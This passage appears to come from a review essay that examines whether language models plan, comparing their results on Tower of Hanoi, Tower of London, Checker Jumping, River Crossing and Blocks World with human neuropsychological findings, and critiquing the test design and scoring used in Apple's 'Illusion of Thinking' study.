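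For patients with Parkinson's disease or stroke, AICON predicted the order of difficulty significantly better than the other methods on both measures. For people with mild cognitive impairment, its advantage was smaller and not significant. For healthy people, the two-way search did at least as well as AICON. Migacev and colleagues conclude that people rely more on reacting to the current board when their ability to plan declines. An earlier paper had already noted that AICON's failures resembled those of Parkinson's patients, so the idea for this comparison came before the results.

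The evidence that patients react instead of planning is weaker than the evidence that AICON predicts their difficulties. Breadth-first search is a poor model of how people plan, because they do not examine every possible sequence of moves. Migacev and colleagues cite earlier work in which it matched healthy people poorly, while planners that adjusted how far they looked ahead matched them best. A planner that looked only one or two moves ahead might predict the patients' difficulties as well as AICON does, but the study did not include one.

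AICON also had an advantage because the researchers tuned its two settings to human results, while the search had no settings to tune. Testing on unseen problems limits this advantage but doesn't remove it. The significance tests compared methods within each group, so they don't show that the groups differed. All the results come from one set of 24 problems. Every method easily separated easy problems from hard ones, but AICON was least reliable at ranking the hardest problems, where planning should matter most.

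It is also debatable how far AICON avoids planning. It doesn't simulate future positions, but it can chain together any number of preparatory moves, and the researchers set its goals so that it fills the lowest places on the pegs first. This is much like Simon's perceptual strategy, in which a solver deals with the largest misplaced disk and whatever is in its way. Still, the study shows that a program can reproduce much of the human order of difficulty without working out a sequence of moves in advance. A patient's failures on the harder problems are therefore not enough to show that the patient tried to plan and did it badly.

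### Which versions force people to plan?

Moving a full tower from one peg to another does not require planning, however many disks there are, because the same pattern of moves always works. All the Tower of Hanoi puzzles in the Apple study were full-tower moves. Repeating any single problem also makes it a weaker test of planning, since the solver can memorize the moves.

The move pattern fails when the disks start out scattered. If the goal is a full tower, though, a solver can still find the best next move from the current board alone by checking the disks from largest to smallest, as described earlier. Whether this counts as planning depends partly on how planning is defined, because the solver works out a chain of subgoals but never a sequence of moves, and it can forget the chain after each turn.

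Even this method can fail if the disks are scattered at both the start and the goal. Suppose disk 3 is on peg A, disks 1 and 2 are on peg C, and the solver has to swap them. The obvious approach is to move disk 3 straight to its goal.

| Route | Steps | Total moves |
|---|---|---|
| Disk 3 straight to C | Small disks to B (3 moves), disk 3 to C (1), small disks to A (3) | 7 |
| Disk 3 by way of B | Disk 3 to B (1 move), small disks to A (3), disk 3 to C (1) | 5 |

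A solver who has not seen this kind of problem before needs to plan by comparing the two routes before moving. The students in Welsh and Huizinga's study did worse on problems with a scattered goal than on problems that ended in a tower, at least when the solution took 11 moves or more. That result fits this analysis, although a scattered goal is also harder to read and remember.

People can solve some Tower of London problems with little or no planning, by putting each ball straight into its final place. But the test has many combinations of start and goal, so there is no single pattern to memorise, and trial and error loses points because examiners usually give credit only for a shortest solution. Problems that require a deeper search are better tests of planning, and the TOL-F includes these in a balanced set.

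An examiner can most strongly require planning by asking for the whole solution before the first move, as Ward and Allport did. A player who reacts to each new position must then imagine those positions. This doesn't help with a full Tower of Hanoi, because a player who knows the move pattern can recite every move in advance. The examiner would also need to use scattered arrangements that the player has not seen before.

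## Do models plan, or recall a method and fail to carry it out?

A model that writes a wrong list of moves may have found no method, recalled a method that fits a similar puzzle but not this one, or made a mistake while carrying out a good method. It scores zero in each case. Changes to the test can help separate these causes. Supplying a method should help only a model that has no good method of its own, and changing the rules should hurt a model more if it relies on recall than if it works out its moves.

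### Supplying the algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues added pseudocode for the recursive solution to their usual Tower of Hanoi prompt. They expected this to help, because finding a method should take much more computation than following one. But accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same number of disks.

"The Illusion of Thinking" reports that giving models pseudocode for the Tower of Hanoi did not improve their results, and concludes that they have trouble following logical steps even when they don't have to discover them. Pushkin and Abbé favour the explanation that the models already knew the algorithm, so the pseudocode added nothing and the bottleneck was elsewhere. They cite Lawsen's report that the same models could write a program to solve the puzzle, which suggests that the models understood the method but failed to carry it out.

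Apple's conclusion is too strong if it means the models cannot follow a procedure at all, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk tower. At most, the test shows that the models could not follow the procedure for long enough. They may have made slips, stopped early or lost track of the disks, and supplying the algorithm prevents none of these.

The result is also less informative at some sizes than at others. Suppose a model finds the method in half of its attempts. If it can carry out the method without error only 2% of the time on eight disks, supplying the method raises its success rate from 1% to 2%, a difference too small to detect in 25 attempts. If it can do so 80% of the time on six disks, its success rate there rises from 40% to 80%. The sizes just below the collapse are therefore the most informative. Since Shojaee and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement,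 a missing method was probably not the main problem on the Tower of Hanoi.

The form of the algorithm may have limited its usefulness. A solver who follows the recursion by hand has to remember unfinished goals, and the prompt offered the pseudocode only as an optional aid. Pushkin and Abbé instead supplied the rule about the smallest disk, which doesn't require remembering goals. In their tests, models generally did better when they made each move in a separate response than when they wrote the whole solution in one. The models had the same rule in both conditions, so the difference must come from the demands of a long response.

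### The same test on Checker Jumping

Critics had objected that the Tower of Hanoi is a poor puzzle for this test because its algorithm is so well known. Shojaee and colleagues therefore repeated the test on Checker Jumping, which is probably less familiar. They argued that if the critics were right, supplying the algorithm should clearly help there. It made no meaningful difference, which they took as evidence of a general weakness in carrying out logical steps.

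The reasoning is sound, but the pseudocode describes a backtracking search rather than a direct method. The search tries each possible move in turn and goes back when it gets stuck. The pseudocode also never defines the function it uses to make and check moves. A solver who follows it still has to find the solution by trial and error.

The smallest interesting board, with two checkers of each colour, shows the difference. It starts as R R _ B B. Red moves right and blue moves left. Suppose a red checker has just slid into the gap.

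| Board | How the solver gets there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| R _ R B B | Position after the first move | Two legal moves |
| _ R R B B | The left red checker slides right | No legal move remains |
| R B R _ B | A blue checker jumps left over a red one | The shortest solution continues |

Apple's pseudocode scans the board from the left, so it tries the losing slide before the winning jump. Traced by hand, it makes 14 trial moves, six of which it takes back, to find an eight-move solution. A model that followed it exactly would need more steps than one that chose the right moves from the start. The test therefore does not isolate execution, and the lack of improvement does not answer the critics.

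Pushkin and Abbé's prompt for the same puzzle does contain a direct method. It lists three patterns that lead to a dead end, such as a gap followed by two red checkers that have not yet reached their final places. Any legal move that avoids these patterns keeps the solver on a shortest solution. On the board above, this rule immediately excludes the slide.

They then measured how accurately o4-mini chose a move and how accurately it updated the board afterwards, using 32 votes for each. Its accuracy on complete steps was close to its accuracy on updating alone, so updating the board was the main limit on its accuracy. Apple's test needed to separate these two parts as well. With the direct method and one move per response, o4-mini could still finish some puzzles with 11 checkers of each colour, which take 143 moves. The models Apple tested collapsed at four of each colour, which takes 24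 moves. The comparison is loose because the models and response formats differ, but lacking a method may well have mattered more on Checker Jumping than on Tower of Hanoi.

### A hundred moves on one puzzle and four on another

Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first error around move 100 on the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but as early as move 4 on River Crossing with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues attribute the difference to a likely scarcity of larger River Crossing puzzles in the training data. River Crossing could instead be harder to search.

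Utsho and colleagues count 2^(2n+1) possible arrangements in River Crossing with n pairs, because each of the 2n people and the boat can be on either bank. Many of these arrangements break the safety rule.

| | Tower of Hanoi, eight disks | River Crossing, three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest solution | 255 moves | 11 moves |
| Possible arrangements | 6,561 | At most 128 |
| Choices for the first move | 2, both legal | 21 boatloads, 9 of them safe |

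A program could examine every River Crossing arrangement almost instantly, but the last row shows that each move is harder to check. A Tower of Hanoi move requires one comparison between two disks, whereas a crossing can break the safety rule in the boat or on either bank. A solver that often misjudges safety will fail early, even if there are few arrangements to search.

The Apple team printed part of Claude's reasoning on a puzzle with only two pairs, and it fits this explanation. Claude repeatedly rejected legal positions by wrongly treating an actor's agent as absent. It then accepted a crossing that left an actor with the other actor's agent, and declared the solution correct. The prompt included a valid solution for two pairs as an example of the answer format, so a lack of examples cannot explain this failure. The researchers chose the passage to illustrate an error, so it does not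 show how common such errors were.

A scarcity of examples also does not easily explain why the models failed on the three-pair puzzle. Larger versions may be rare, but this one has the same structure as a medieval problem about three couples crossing a river, which puzzle books have reprinted for centuries. The models may not have recognised it because it has actors and agents in place of couples.

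Plan length is a poor guide to difficulty in other planning problems too. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model without a reasoning mode. It solved 27 of 40 Blocks World problems but almost none, at any plan length, in Logistics, where vehicles deliver packages. The shortest plans were about as long in both, with a median of four actions in Blocks World and five in Logistics. Logistics is also a standard test for planning programs, so scarce examples are not an obvious explanation here either.

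Only an experimenter who controls the training data can test familiarity directly. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. The model failed on only two of 3,000 new scrambled boards. Yet it also failed on a board one move from completion and on one that was already solved. On both, it made a few unnecessary moves and then tried to move a blocked tile.

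Bhatia's model failed on nearly solved boards because such boards are very rare among random ones. About one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training set probably contained none. For this model, familiarity mattered much more than the length of the solution. The experiment cannot show how much familiarity matters for a general model, because Bhatia's model was trained only on one teacher program's solutions. It does show that a model can score well on hard puzzles and still fail trivial ones.

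### Renaming the blocks

Researchers can make a familiar puzzle look unfamiliar by renaming its parts without changing its structure. Kambhampati's group began doing this in 2022 with the problems that became PlanBench, a widely used set of planning tests for language models. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules as Blocks World, but the names of its actions and relations are unrelated to blocks or stacking. A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions because it uses only the rules. Early language models did far worse on the renamed version, and some solved none of its problems.

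Debnath and colleagues gradually replaced the names in the same 40 problems with meaningless tokens. Qwen solved 67.5% with the original names, 47.5% with half of them replaced, and 40% with all of them replaced. It never refused to answer. The additional failures came from badly formed actions and actions that the rules did not allow at that point.

Those errors complicate the usual inference that a model that does worse after renaming must have relied on recall. Meaningless names are harder to copy correctly and to connect with their rules, so renaming can increase slips even in a model that has a sound plan. The small sample also leaves the size of the effect uncertain, with 95% intervals of 52% to 80% for the original names and 26% to 55% for the fully renamed ones.

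Newer models are much less sensitive to names. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 45 new problems in each of eight domains and replaced the names of all actions, relations and objects with random strings. PlanBench's Blocks World problems have at most five blocks, while some of the new ones have hundreds. The models worked without tools, and any valid plan counted.

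| Model | All domains, original names (of 360) | All domains, renamed | Blocks World, original names (of 45) | Blocks World, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |

DeepSeek-R1, one of the main models in the Apple study, solved less than half as many Blocks World problems when the names in them were changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many as before. With the original names, it solved more problems than the best conventional planner in the comparison, which solved 234 with a limit of half an hour per problem. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

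Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that, even with meaningless names, it consistently identified four of the eight domains from their structure, including Blocks World, and never identified the other four. But there is little sign in the scores that this helped. With meaningless names, it solved seven fewer problems in the domains it recognised (down from 104 to 97) and seven fewer in those it did not (down from 141 to 134). If recognition had protected its performance, the losses should have been larger in the unrecognised domains. The model also compensated for the loss of meaningful names by writing much more reasoning.

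Some models are now close to solving PlanBench. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without help, averaged 97% on four PlanBench tasks, including Mystery Blocksworld, with little variation between tasks. GPT-5 mini averaged 76.6%, and its scores varied much more from task to task.

Even a perfect score on renamed Blocks World does not prove that a model plans. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This method needs no search, works for any number of blocks, and moves each block at most twice. It is acceptable because the plan does not have to be the shortest. The method would not work in Apple's Blocks World, which had only three stacks.

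### Towers with changed rules

Changing the rules is a stricter test than changing the names, because a familiar method may no longer be the right one. *Artificial Neuropsychology* (Vazquez, 2023) disguised the three-disk tower as a story about a crane moving water filters between holes in the ground. The story also relaxed the stacking rule. A filter broke the one below only if it weighed more than twice as much, so the middle filter could rest on the smallest.

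This makes it possible to solve the puzzle in five moves instead of seven. The solver moves the smallest platform to the spare hole, puts the middle one on top of it, moves the largest to the goal, and then moves the other two. The GPT models of the time used the standard tower method, which was legal but too long, and GPT-4 took seven moves in every attempt. When Vazquez added a hint that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, GPT-4 stopped using that method but broke platforms every time.

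We would expect this if the models recalled a method that did not fit the puzzle. The study had only three attempts per condition, and the models are long out of date. Five programmers averaged 6.4 moves on the version without the hint, so people did not always find the shortest solution either.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found a similar pattern across 97 well-known puzzles. The researchers rewrote each puzzle so that it looked much the same but had an obvious answer, and every model did much better on the originals than on these trivial versions. To check whether the familiar wording was responsible, they also moved some of the trivial versions to new settings while keeping their logic. If a model fails a trivial puzzle in its familiar wording but solves it in a new setting, it must be able to do the reasoning, and the resemblance to a famous puzzle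 misled it.

Testing a model on new instances of a puzzle does not rule out a recalled method. Srivastava and colleagues generate tower puzzles with different labels and numbers of disks, so that a model is very unlikely to have seen the exact problem. They acknowledge that this prevents only the memorisation of particular problems, but they consider learning a general method from similar problems to be genuine algorithmic learning that should earn credit. That is reasonable for a test of whether a model can solve tower puzzles, but a test of planning needs problems that the learned method alone cannot solve.

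Tower of Hanoi puzzles with random start and goal arrangements are better for telling planning apart from recall. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses such puzzles, with three to five disks, as an environment for language models that make one move at a time. Adding a fourth peg would also help. A solver that uses the extra peg well can move an eight-disk tower in 33 moves, while one that ignores it can still finish but needs at least 255.

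### What three solvers would score

Three simplified solvers show what these variants can reveal. The planner works out its moves from the rules and makes no execution errors, but can look only a limited number of moves ahead. The reciter carries out the standard tower method perfectly and never adapts it. The careless executor has a shortest solution to every variant but gets one move in 100 wrong.

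| Eight-disk puzzle | Planner | Reciter | Careless executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tower, 255 moves | Low, because the search is deep | 100% | 8% |
| Full tower with new names | Same as above | 100% if it recognises the tower, otherwise near zero | 8%, or less if the names are hard to copy |
| Scattered start and goal, 31 moves, shallow search | High | Near zero | 73% |
| Fourth peg, 33 moves | Higher than on the full tower | 100% if any legal solution counts, zero if only the shortest does | 72% |
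| New restriction that blocks the standard solution, about 31 moves | High if the search is shallow | Zero | About 73% |

The full tower is the worst of these tests for identifying a planner, because the reciter gets a perfect score while the planner and the careless executor both do badly, for different reasons. The short scattered problems distinguish the reciter from the other two. Increasing the search depth at a fixed length would distinguish the planner from the careless executor, because only the planner's score should fall.

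Detecting a recalled method depends as much on the scoring rule as on the puzzle. Apple's scoring ignored solution length, so a model that overlooked a fourth peg or a relaxed rule would not lose points. To detect one, an experimenter has to count moves, as Vazquez did, or add a restriction that makes the old solution illegal.

A real model can fit more than one of these profiles. DeepSeek-R1 made rare errors on the Tower of Hanoi, like the careless executor, but its drop in accuracy on renamed Blocks World looks more like the reciter's. Models may also recall a method for the four-peg tower, because mathematicians published an efficient one long ago. A restriction invented for the experiment is safer, if the experimenter checks by computer that the puzzle can still be solved and keeps it out of later training data.

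## Solvable problems, clear instructions and fair scoring

An experimenter who changes a puzzle's rules or size has to check that it still has a solution. The first version of Apple's study included impossible River Crossing puzzles and scored the models as failing them. Critics found this fault within days, along with problems in the instructions and scoring that are harder to settle.

### Why six pairs cannot cross in a boat for three

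In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat that holds k people and cannot travel empty. No actor may be with someone else's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, any number of pairs can cross if the boat holds four or more people, but with a smaller boat at most 2k − 1 pairs can cross, which is three pairs for k = 2 and five for k = 3.

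Efimova (2018), in *River Crossing Problems*, proved these limits. The proof depends on what happens when there are agents on both banks. Every actor must then be with their own agent, so each bank holds only whole pairs. For six pairs and a boat for three, the argument runs as follows:

1. The six agents cannot all cross at once, so at some point there must be agents on both banks.
2. When that happens, the agents on the far bank have just arrived in the boat. There are at most three of them, so at most three pairs are on the far bank and at least three on the near one.
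3. Someone has to row back. If all the agents on the far bank return, the solver is back where all six agents are on the near bank. Otherwise whole pairs must remain on both banks, and the boat has room for only one pair. After that pair returns, at least four pairs are on the near bank.
4. On the next crossing, one pair can go over again, which undoes the last step. The only alternative is for all the agents on the near bank to cross together and leave their actors behind. There are at least four of them, and the boat holds three.

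The solver can therefore never get all the agents across. With five pairs, step 3 can leave three pairs on the near bank, and their three agents fit in the boat. If arrangements are distinguished only by how many actors and agents are on each bank, Efimova's formula gives 17 that six pairs can reach, and the goal is not among them.

The result also depends on the rule's exact wording. According to Efimova, the mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia in effect changed the puzzle in 1556 by allowing forbidden groups on a bank just before some of their members boarded the boat. Apple's checker tests the people in the boat and the groups on both banks after each crossing.

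### What the impossible puzzles change

Lawsen argues that the models received zeros for correctly recognising that these puzzles had no solution. That may have happened, but Lawsen gives no example. A zero would have been fair for a model that listed an illegal crossing, even on an impossible puzzle. Apple also discouraged models from answering that a puzzle had no solution by asking how the group should cross and requiring a list of moves.

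In their revision, Shojaee and colleagues kept only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and replied that the models already failed with three pairs. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings. In Efimova's version below, a1, a2 and a3 are the actors, and A1, A2 and A3 are their agents.

| Crossing | In the boat | Near bank afterwards | Far bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1, a2 | a3, A1, A2, A3 | a1, a2 |
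| 2 | a2 returns | a2, a3, A1, A2, A3 | a1 |
| 3 | a2, a3 | A1, A2, A3 | a1, a2, a3 |
| 4 | a1 returns | a1, A1, A2, A3 | a2, a3 |
| 5 | A2, A3 | a1, A1 | a2, a3, A2, A3 |
| 6 | a3, A3 return | a1, a3, A1, A3 | a2, A2 |
| 7 | A1, A3 | a1, a3 | a2, A1, A2, A3 |
| 8 | a2 returns | a1, a2, a3 | A1, A2, A3 |
| 9 | a1, a3 | a2 | a1, a3, A1, A2, A3 |
| 10 | a1 returns | a1, a2 | a3, A1, A2, A3 |
| 11 | a1, a2 | – | Everyone |

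Crossing 6 looks most like a mistake, because a whole pair goes back. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make its first error before that, as early as crossing 4.

The reply is right about the collapse, since impossible puzzles cannot explain a failure on a solvable one. But removing the impossible puzzles leaves only four sizes, and these do not form a scale of difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used a two-person boat for two or three pairs and a three-person boat for more. The shortest solutions for two, three, four and five pairs therefore take 5, 11, 9 and 11 crossings. They describe the number of moves as growing almost linearly with the number of pairs, which is not true of these four puzzles.

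### A hundred pairs can be easier than five

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, with two to 100 pairs and boats for two to four people. They tested each setting ten times. The table compares four of the puzzles. A boatload is any group that fits in the boat, and a safe boatload breaks no rule on the first crossing.

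| Pairs | Boat holds | Crossings | First boatloads | Safe first boatloads | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 11 | 21 | 9 | Little difficulty |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 92 | 18 | Among the two hardest settings |
| 5 | 3 | 11 | 175 | 30 | The hardest setting |
| 100 | 4 | 197 | 66 million | 4.1 million | Solved reliably |

The 100-pair puzzle is easy because the routine described earlier for 20 pairs also works here. Two pairs cross and one pair rows back, which takes 2 × 100 − 3 = 197 crossings in total. Every crossing is safe because only whole pairs move, and the solver only has to track which pairs are across. A solver that has noticed this can ignore the millions of other possible boatloads.

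No such routine works with a boat for three. It can take only one whole pair, and someone has to bring it back, so at some point the solver must separate actors from their agents. With five pairs, all the agents can get across in only one way. Three agents cross to join their actors, who must already be on the far bank. One pair then rows back, and the three agents now on the near bank cross together.

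A constant error rate per crossing cannot explain these results. If Gemini solved the 100-pair puzzle nine times in ten, it made about one error per 1,900 crossings. At that rate, it should have solved any 11-crossing puzzle more than 99% of the time.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the small number of valid solutions near the limit of what is possible. They compare it to the sharp peak in difficulty that computer scientists have found in random logic problems. This explanation is incomplete, because Gemini easily solved the puzzle with three pairs and a boat for two, which is also at the limit. That puzzle has the same kind of bottleneck, with two agents at a time instead of three, and its solution is also 11 crossings long.

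The five-pair puzzle has more people to track and many more possible boatloads than the three-pair puzzle. The three-pair puzzle is also famous, and Efimova traces it to a collection from about 800 attributed to the scholar Alcuin, so Gemini may have remembered its solution. An experimenter could reduce the role of memory by using a less familiar version, such as one from 1879 in which an island in the river lets any number of pairs cross in a boat for two.

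The researchers also mistakenly suggest that puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three have more solutions and are easier. By their own condition, those puzzles have no solutions. Their main result is still useful because it shows that length alone was not an obstacle, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, could write out almost 200 correct crossings. But the solver needs hardly any planning once it has found the routine to repeat, so the 100-pair result is weaker evidence of planning than the number of pairs suggests.

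### Asking for the shortest solution

Lawsen found a different mismatch in Blocks World. The prompt called for the "minimum sequence of moves", but the checker accepted any valid sequence, so a model that followed the instruction had to solve a harder problem than the scoring required.

Apple's four-block puzzle shows the difference. The first stack starts with B on top of A, the second with D on top of C, and the third is empty. The goal is a single stack in the first position with D, B, C and A in order from bottom to top.

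| Move | Shortest solution | A longer solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B onto D | B to the third stack |
| 2 | A to the third stack | A onto B |
| 3 | B onto A | D to the first stack |
| 4 | D to the first stack | A onto C |
| 5 | B onto D | B onto D |
| 6 | C onto B | A to the third stack |
| 7 | A onto C | C onto B |
| 8 | – | A onto C |

Apple's checker would have accepted both. But a model following the prompt literally could not stop after finding the eight-move solution. It would have to look for a shorter one, and then rule out a solution in six moves.

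Lawsen did not test whether the wording lowered any scores. Finding the shortest solution is hard in general, but Apple's puzzles follow a regular pattern, and a solver that detects it may find the shortest solution easily.

The revised paper gives the instruction as "Find the sequence of moves", although its description of the puzzle still gives the minimum number of moves as the objective. The new wording doesn't show how much the old one mattered, but an experimenter could test this by giving the same model the same puzzles with each wording.

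Shojaee and colleagues made the same change to the prompt for Checker Jumping, where the word "minimum" made no difference to the task. Checkers cannot move backwards, and each of the N red checkers has to pass each of the N blue ones, which takes exactly N² jumps. Each of the 2N checkers has to advance N + 1 cells. Jumps cover two cells each, and slides cover the remaining 2N(N + 1) − 2N² = 2N cells one at a time. Every solution therefore has N² + 2N moves. A model that did not work this out could still have searched needlessly for a shorter solution.

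### Answers in the wrong format

Before checking a solution, Shojaee and colleagues removed comments, converted the moves to the requested format and filtered out anything that still did not fit. This prevents a stray bracket from counting as a failure of reasoning. In their tests of newer models, Utsho and colleagues instead failed any move in the wrong format.

A score can mislead whether the experimenter counts unusable answers as failures or leaves them out. Suppose a model makes 25 attempts and produces ten correct lists, five wrong ones and ten answers with no usable list. It scores 40% if the unusable answers count as failures and 67% if the experimenter leaves them out. The higher score is fair only if the unusable answers are unrelated to the puzzle's difficulty. If the model tends to produce them when it cannot find a solution, leaving them out removes failures and inflates the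 score.

The number of answers behind Apple's published scores appears to have varied. The paper describes 25 attempts at each puzzle, but DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% on the eight-disk tower is impossible with 25 answers. It could be four successes out of 22, with three answers filtered out, or two out of 11. The model's 44.1% on the four-block puzzle requires at least 34 answers. Reporting the number of usable answers beside each score would remove the doubt.

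A scoring program can also accept illegal moves. In Checker Jumping, a piece may jump only over a piece of the other colour. The procedure that Utsho and colleagues print requires only that the cell in between is occupied, so it would accept a red piece jumping over another red piece. Testing the program on deliberately illegal solutions before the experiment would reveal such errors.

### Scoring refusals and claims of impossibility

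A refusal is different from an answer in the wrong format, which a person can still understand. How to score a refusal depends on the purpose of the test. It is a failure for someone who needs the full list, but closer to a missing answer for a researcher measuring reasoning.

The researcher can at least calculate a range for what the model's success rate would have been if it had always tried. If the ten unusable answers in the example were all refusals, the model could have solved anywhere from none to all ten, so the range is 40% to 80%. On the tallest towers in the experiment by Igbinedion and colleagues, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always broke off, the range would run from about zero to nearly 100%.

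A claim that no solution exists needs separate treatment, since it is either true or false.

| Answer | Solvable puzzle | Impossible puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Complete legal solution | Correct | Cannot occur |
| List with an illegal move | Wrong | Wrong |
| "No solution exists" | Wrong | Correct |
| Refusal to write out the solution | No attempt | No attempt |
| Unreadable answer | Format failure | Format failure |

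Impossible puzzles can be good test items under this scheme if the prompt allows "no solution" as an answer. They have to appear alongside solvable ones, or a model that always answered "no solution" would get full marks. A model can wrongly claim that a puzzle is impossible, as o4-mini did with some solvable River Crossing puzzles in tests by Khan and colleagues. With a boat for three, the solvable five-pair puzzle and the impossible six-pair puzzle would make a good comparison, because their prompts differ by one number. The experimenter could also ask for a reason. The proof for six pairs is only a few sentences long, so the length of the answer would not explain a model's failure to give it.

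### Instructions and scores in people

The students in Fum and Del Missier's tower test experiment rarely found a shortest solution, but Apple's checker would have accepted every solution they completed. The same performance can therefore score very poorly or almost perfectly, depending on whether extra moves count as errors.

The standard Tower of London avoids the mismatch that Lawsen found in Blocks World, because players know the minimum number of moves and have to match it. The number is also a hint, since a player who knows that a problem takes four moves can reject a five-move plan before touching a ball.

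Instructions also affect timing. The students asked to save moves paused for much longer before starting than those asked to be quick, so a researcher who compares planning times from two studies needs to know what each group was told.

Examiners can also record broken rules separately from unsolved problems. Suppose one person tries to move a ball from under another, corrects the mistake and solves the problem, while a second person follows every rule but never reaches the goal. Apple's accuracy score treats both as failures, because one illegal move ends the first person's attempt. The researchers recorded the type of the first error, and publishing those counts for each puzzle size would help to separate trouble following the rules from trouble finding a solution.

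Studies of children support the warning by Brancaccio and colleagues that different scores may not measure the same construct. Accuracy on the Tower of London rises with age and reaches adult levels by about 14. The time before the first move increases with age in some studies, particularly on complex problems, but decreases during childhood and early adolescence in others. If it measured the same ability as accuracy, it should change in a consistent direction. A longer pause could mean more careful planning or slower thinking.

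Some versions of the test allow several attempts at a problem. A person with a 40% chance on each of three independent attempts has a 78% chance of solving it at least once. DeepSeek-R1 solves the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of attempts, so its chance of solving it at least once in 25 independent attempts is over 99%. The model can solve the puzzle if one success is enough, but it can't do so reliably.

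Brancaccio and colleagues build on a statistical model that allows for careless errors by people who have mastered a problem and lucky guesses by people who have not. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of having mastered a problem, and that people who have mastered it solve it 90% of the time, while others solve it 10% of the time. One failure then lowers the probability of mastery from 50% to 10%, so the problem is a good test item.

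For testing whether a solver knows the method, a tall Tower of Hanoi is much worse than a short one. A solver that knows the method but gets one move in 100 wrong solves a nine-disk tower only 0.6% of the time. If solvers that don't know the method never succeed, 25 failures in a row lower the probability that a solver knows it only from 50% to 46%.

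## Do puzzle scores predict performance elsewhere?

A puzzle can have clear instructions, fair scoring and a guaranteed solution and still be a poor predictor of performance on other tasks. If the Tower of Hanoi measures planning or reasoning in general, people and models that do badly on it should also do badly on other tasks that need those abilities. Psychologists have compared clinical test scores with how well people do everyday activities such as shopping and paying bills. Researchers can compare models' puzzle scores with their performance on other benchmarks and in real work.

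### Errands instead of disks

Psychologists call a test's relation to everyday life its ecological validity. *Ecological Validity of Virtual Reality Daily Living Activities Screening for Early Dementia* distinguishes two meanings of the term, verisimilitude (how closely the test's demands resemble those of daily life) and veridicality (how well its results relate to measures of real-world performance). A tower task has almost no verisimilitude, because daily life rarely involves moving disks between pegs, but it could still have veridicality.

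Burgess, Alderman and colleagues (2006), in *The case for the development and use of “ecologically valid” measures*, argue that many common executive tests, including the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and the Stroop test, are adaptations of procedures from much older research. Psychologists kept using them partly because the field concentrated on constructs. Burgess and colleagues propose a "function-led" approach, which starts from what people have to do in everyday life and builds a test around it.

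Their examples are the Multiple Errands Test and the Six Element Test. Shallice, who designed the Tower of London, developed the errands test with Burgess. It sends a person to a shopping area with a list of things to buy and find out, and a set of rules to follow. The Six Element Test gives people six simple tasks and too little time to finish them, so they must divide the time sensibly.

*Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test* traces the errands test to patients with frontal lobe damage who did fairly well on standard tests but had serious difficulties in everyday life. Standard tests rarely require people to manage competing tasks or to organise their behaviour for more than a few minutes. In a tower task, the examiner states the goal and tells the person when to start. Someone who can solve six-move tower problems may still forget an appointment or run out of time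 for the most important errand.

However, a review by Chaytor and Schmitter-Edgecombe, summarised in the virtual reality study, covered six studies of standard executive tests, and all six found that scores were related to clinicians' or relatives' ratings of everyday ability. Scores were not related to people's reports about themselves, but those reports may be inaccurate, since people with executive problems can misjudge their own abilities.

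In *Standard measures of executive function in predicting instrumental activities of daily living*, Bell-McGinty, Podell and colleagues found that executive tests explained 54% of the variation in how well 50 older adults managed everyday activities. That figure is probably too high for people in general, because the researchers used a stepwise method, which selects the tests that happen to fit the sample best. With 50 people, even five useless tests would explain about 10% of the variation by chance.

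These results concern executive tests in general, so they do not establish how well a tower score alone predicts how people manage daily life. A lifelike test, such as running errands, may not predict this any better. If nearly everyone completes the errands, their scores will be too similar to predict who will cope at home.

### Clinical tests for models

*Challenging large language models’ “intelligence” with human tools* reports how four models from 2022 and 2023 did on tests that Italian clinicians use to assess prefrontal function. For the Tower of London, the researchers described 12 problems in words and allowed three attempts at each. A model earned three points for solving a problem on the first attempt, two on the second and one on the third.

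| Model | Tower of London (of 36) | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7 | Mixed, with some impaired scores |
| GPT-4 | 8 | Within the normal range |
| Claude 2 | 2 | Mixed, much like GPT-3.5 |
| Llama 2 | 0 | Weak on most |

GPT-3.5's score was below the first percentile for people of every age and education level, and the researchers rated all four models as severely impaired. A clinician who saw GPT-4's profile in a patient would suspect a specific problem with planning. But the models failed mainly by making illegal moves, which can have causes other than poor planning. Judging by its total score, GPT-4 also solved between three and eight of the 12 problems.

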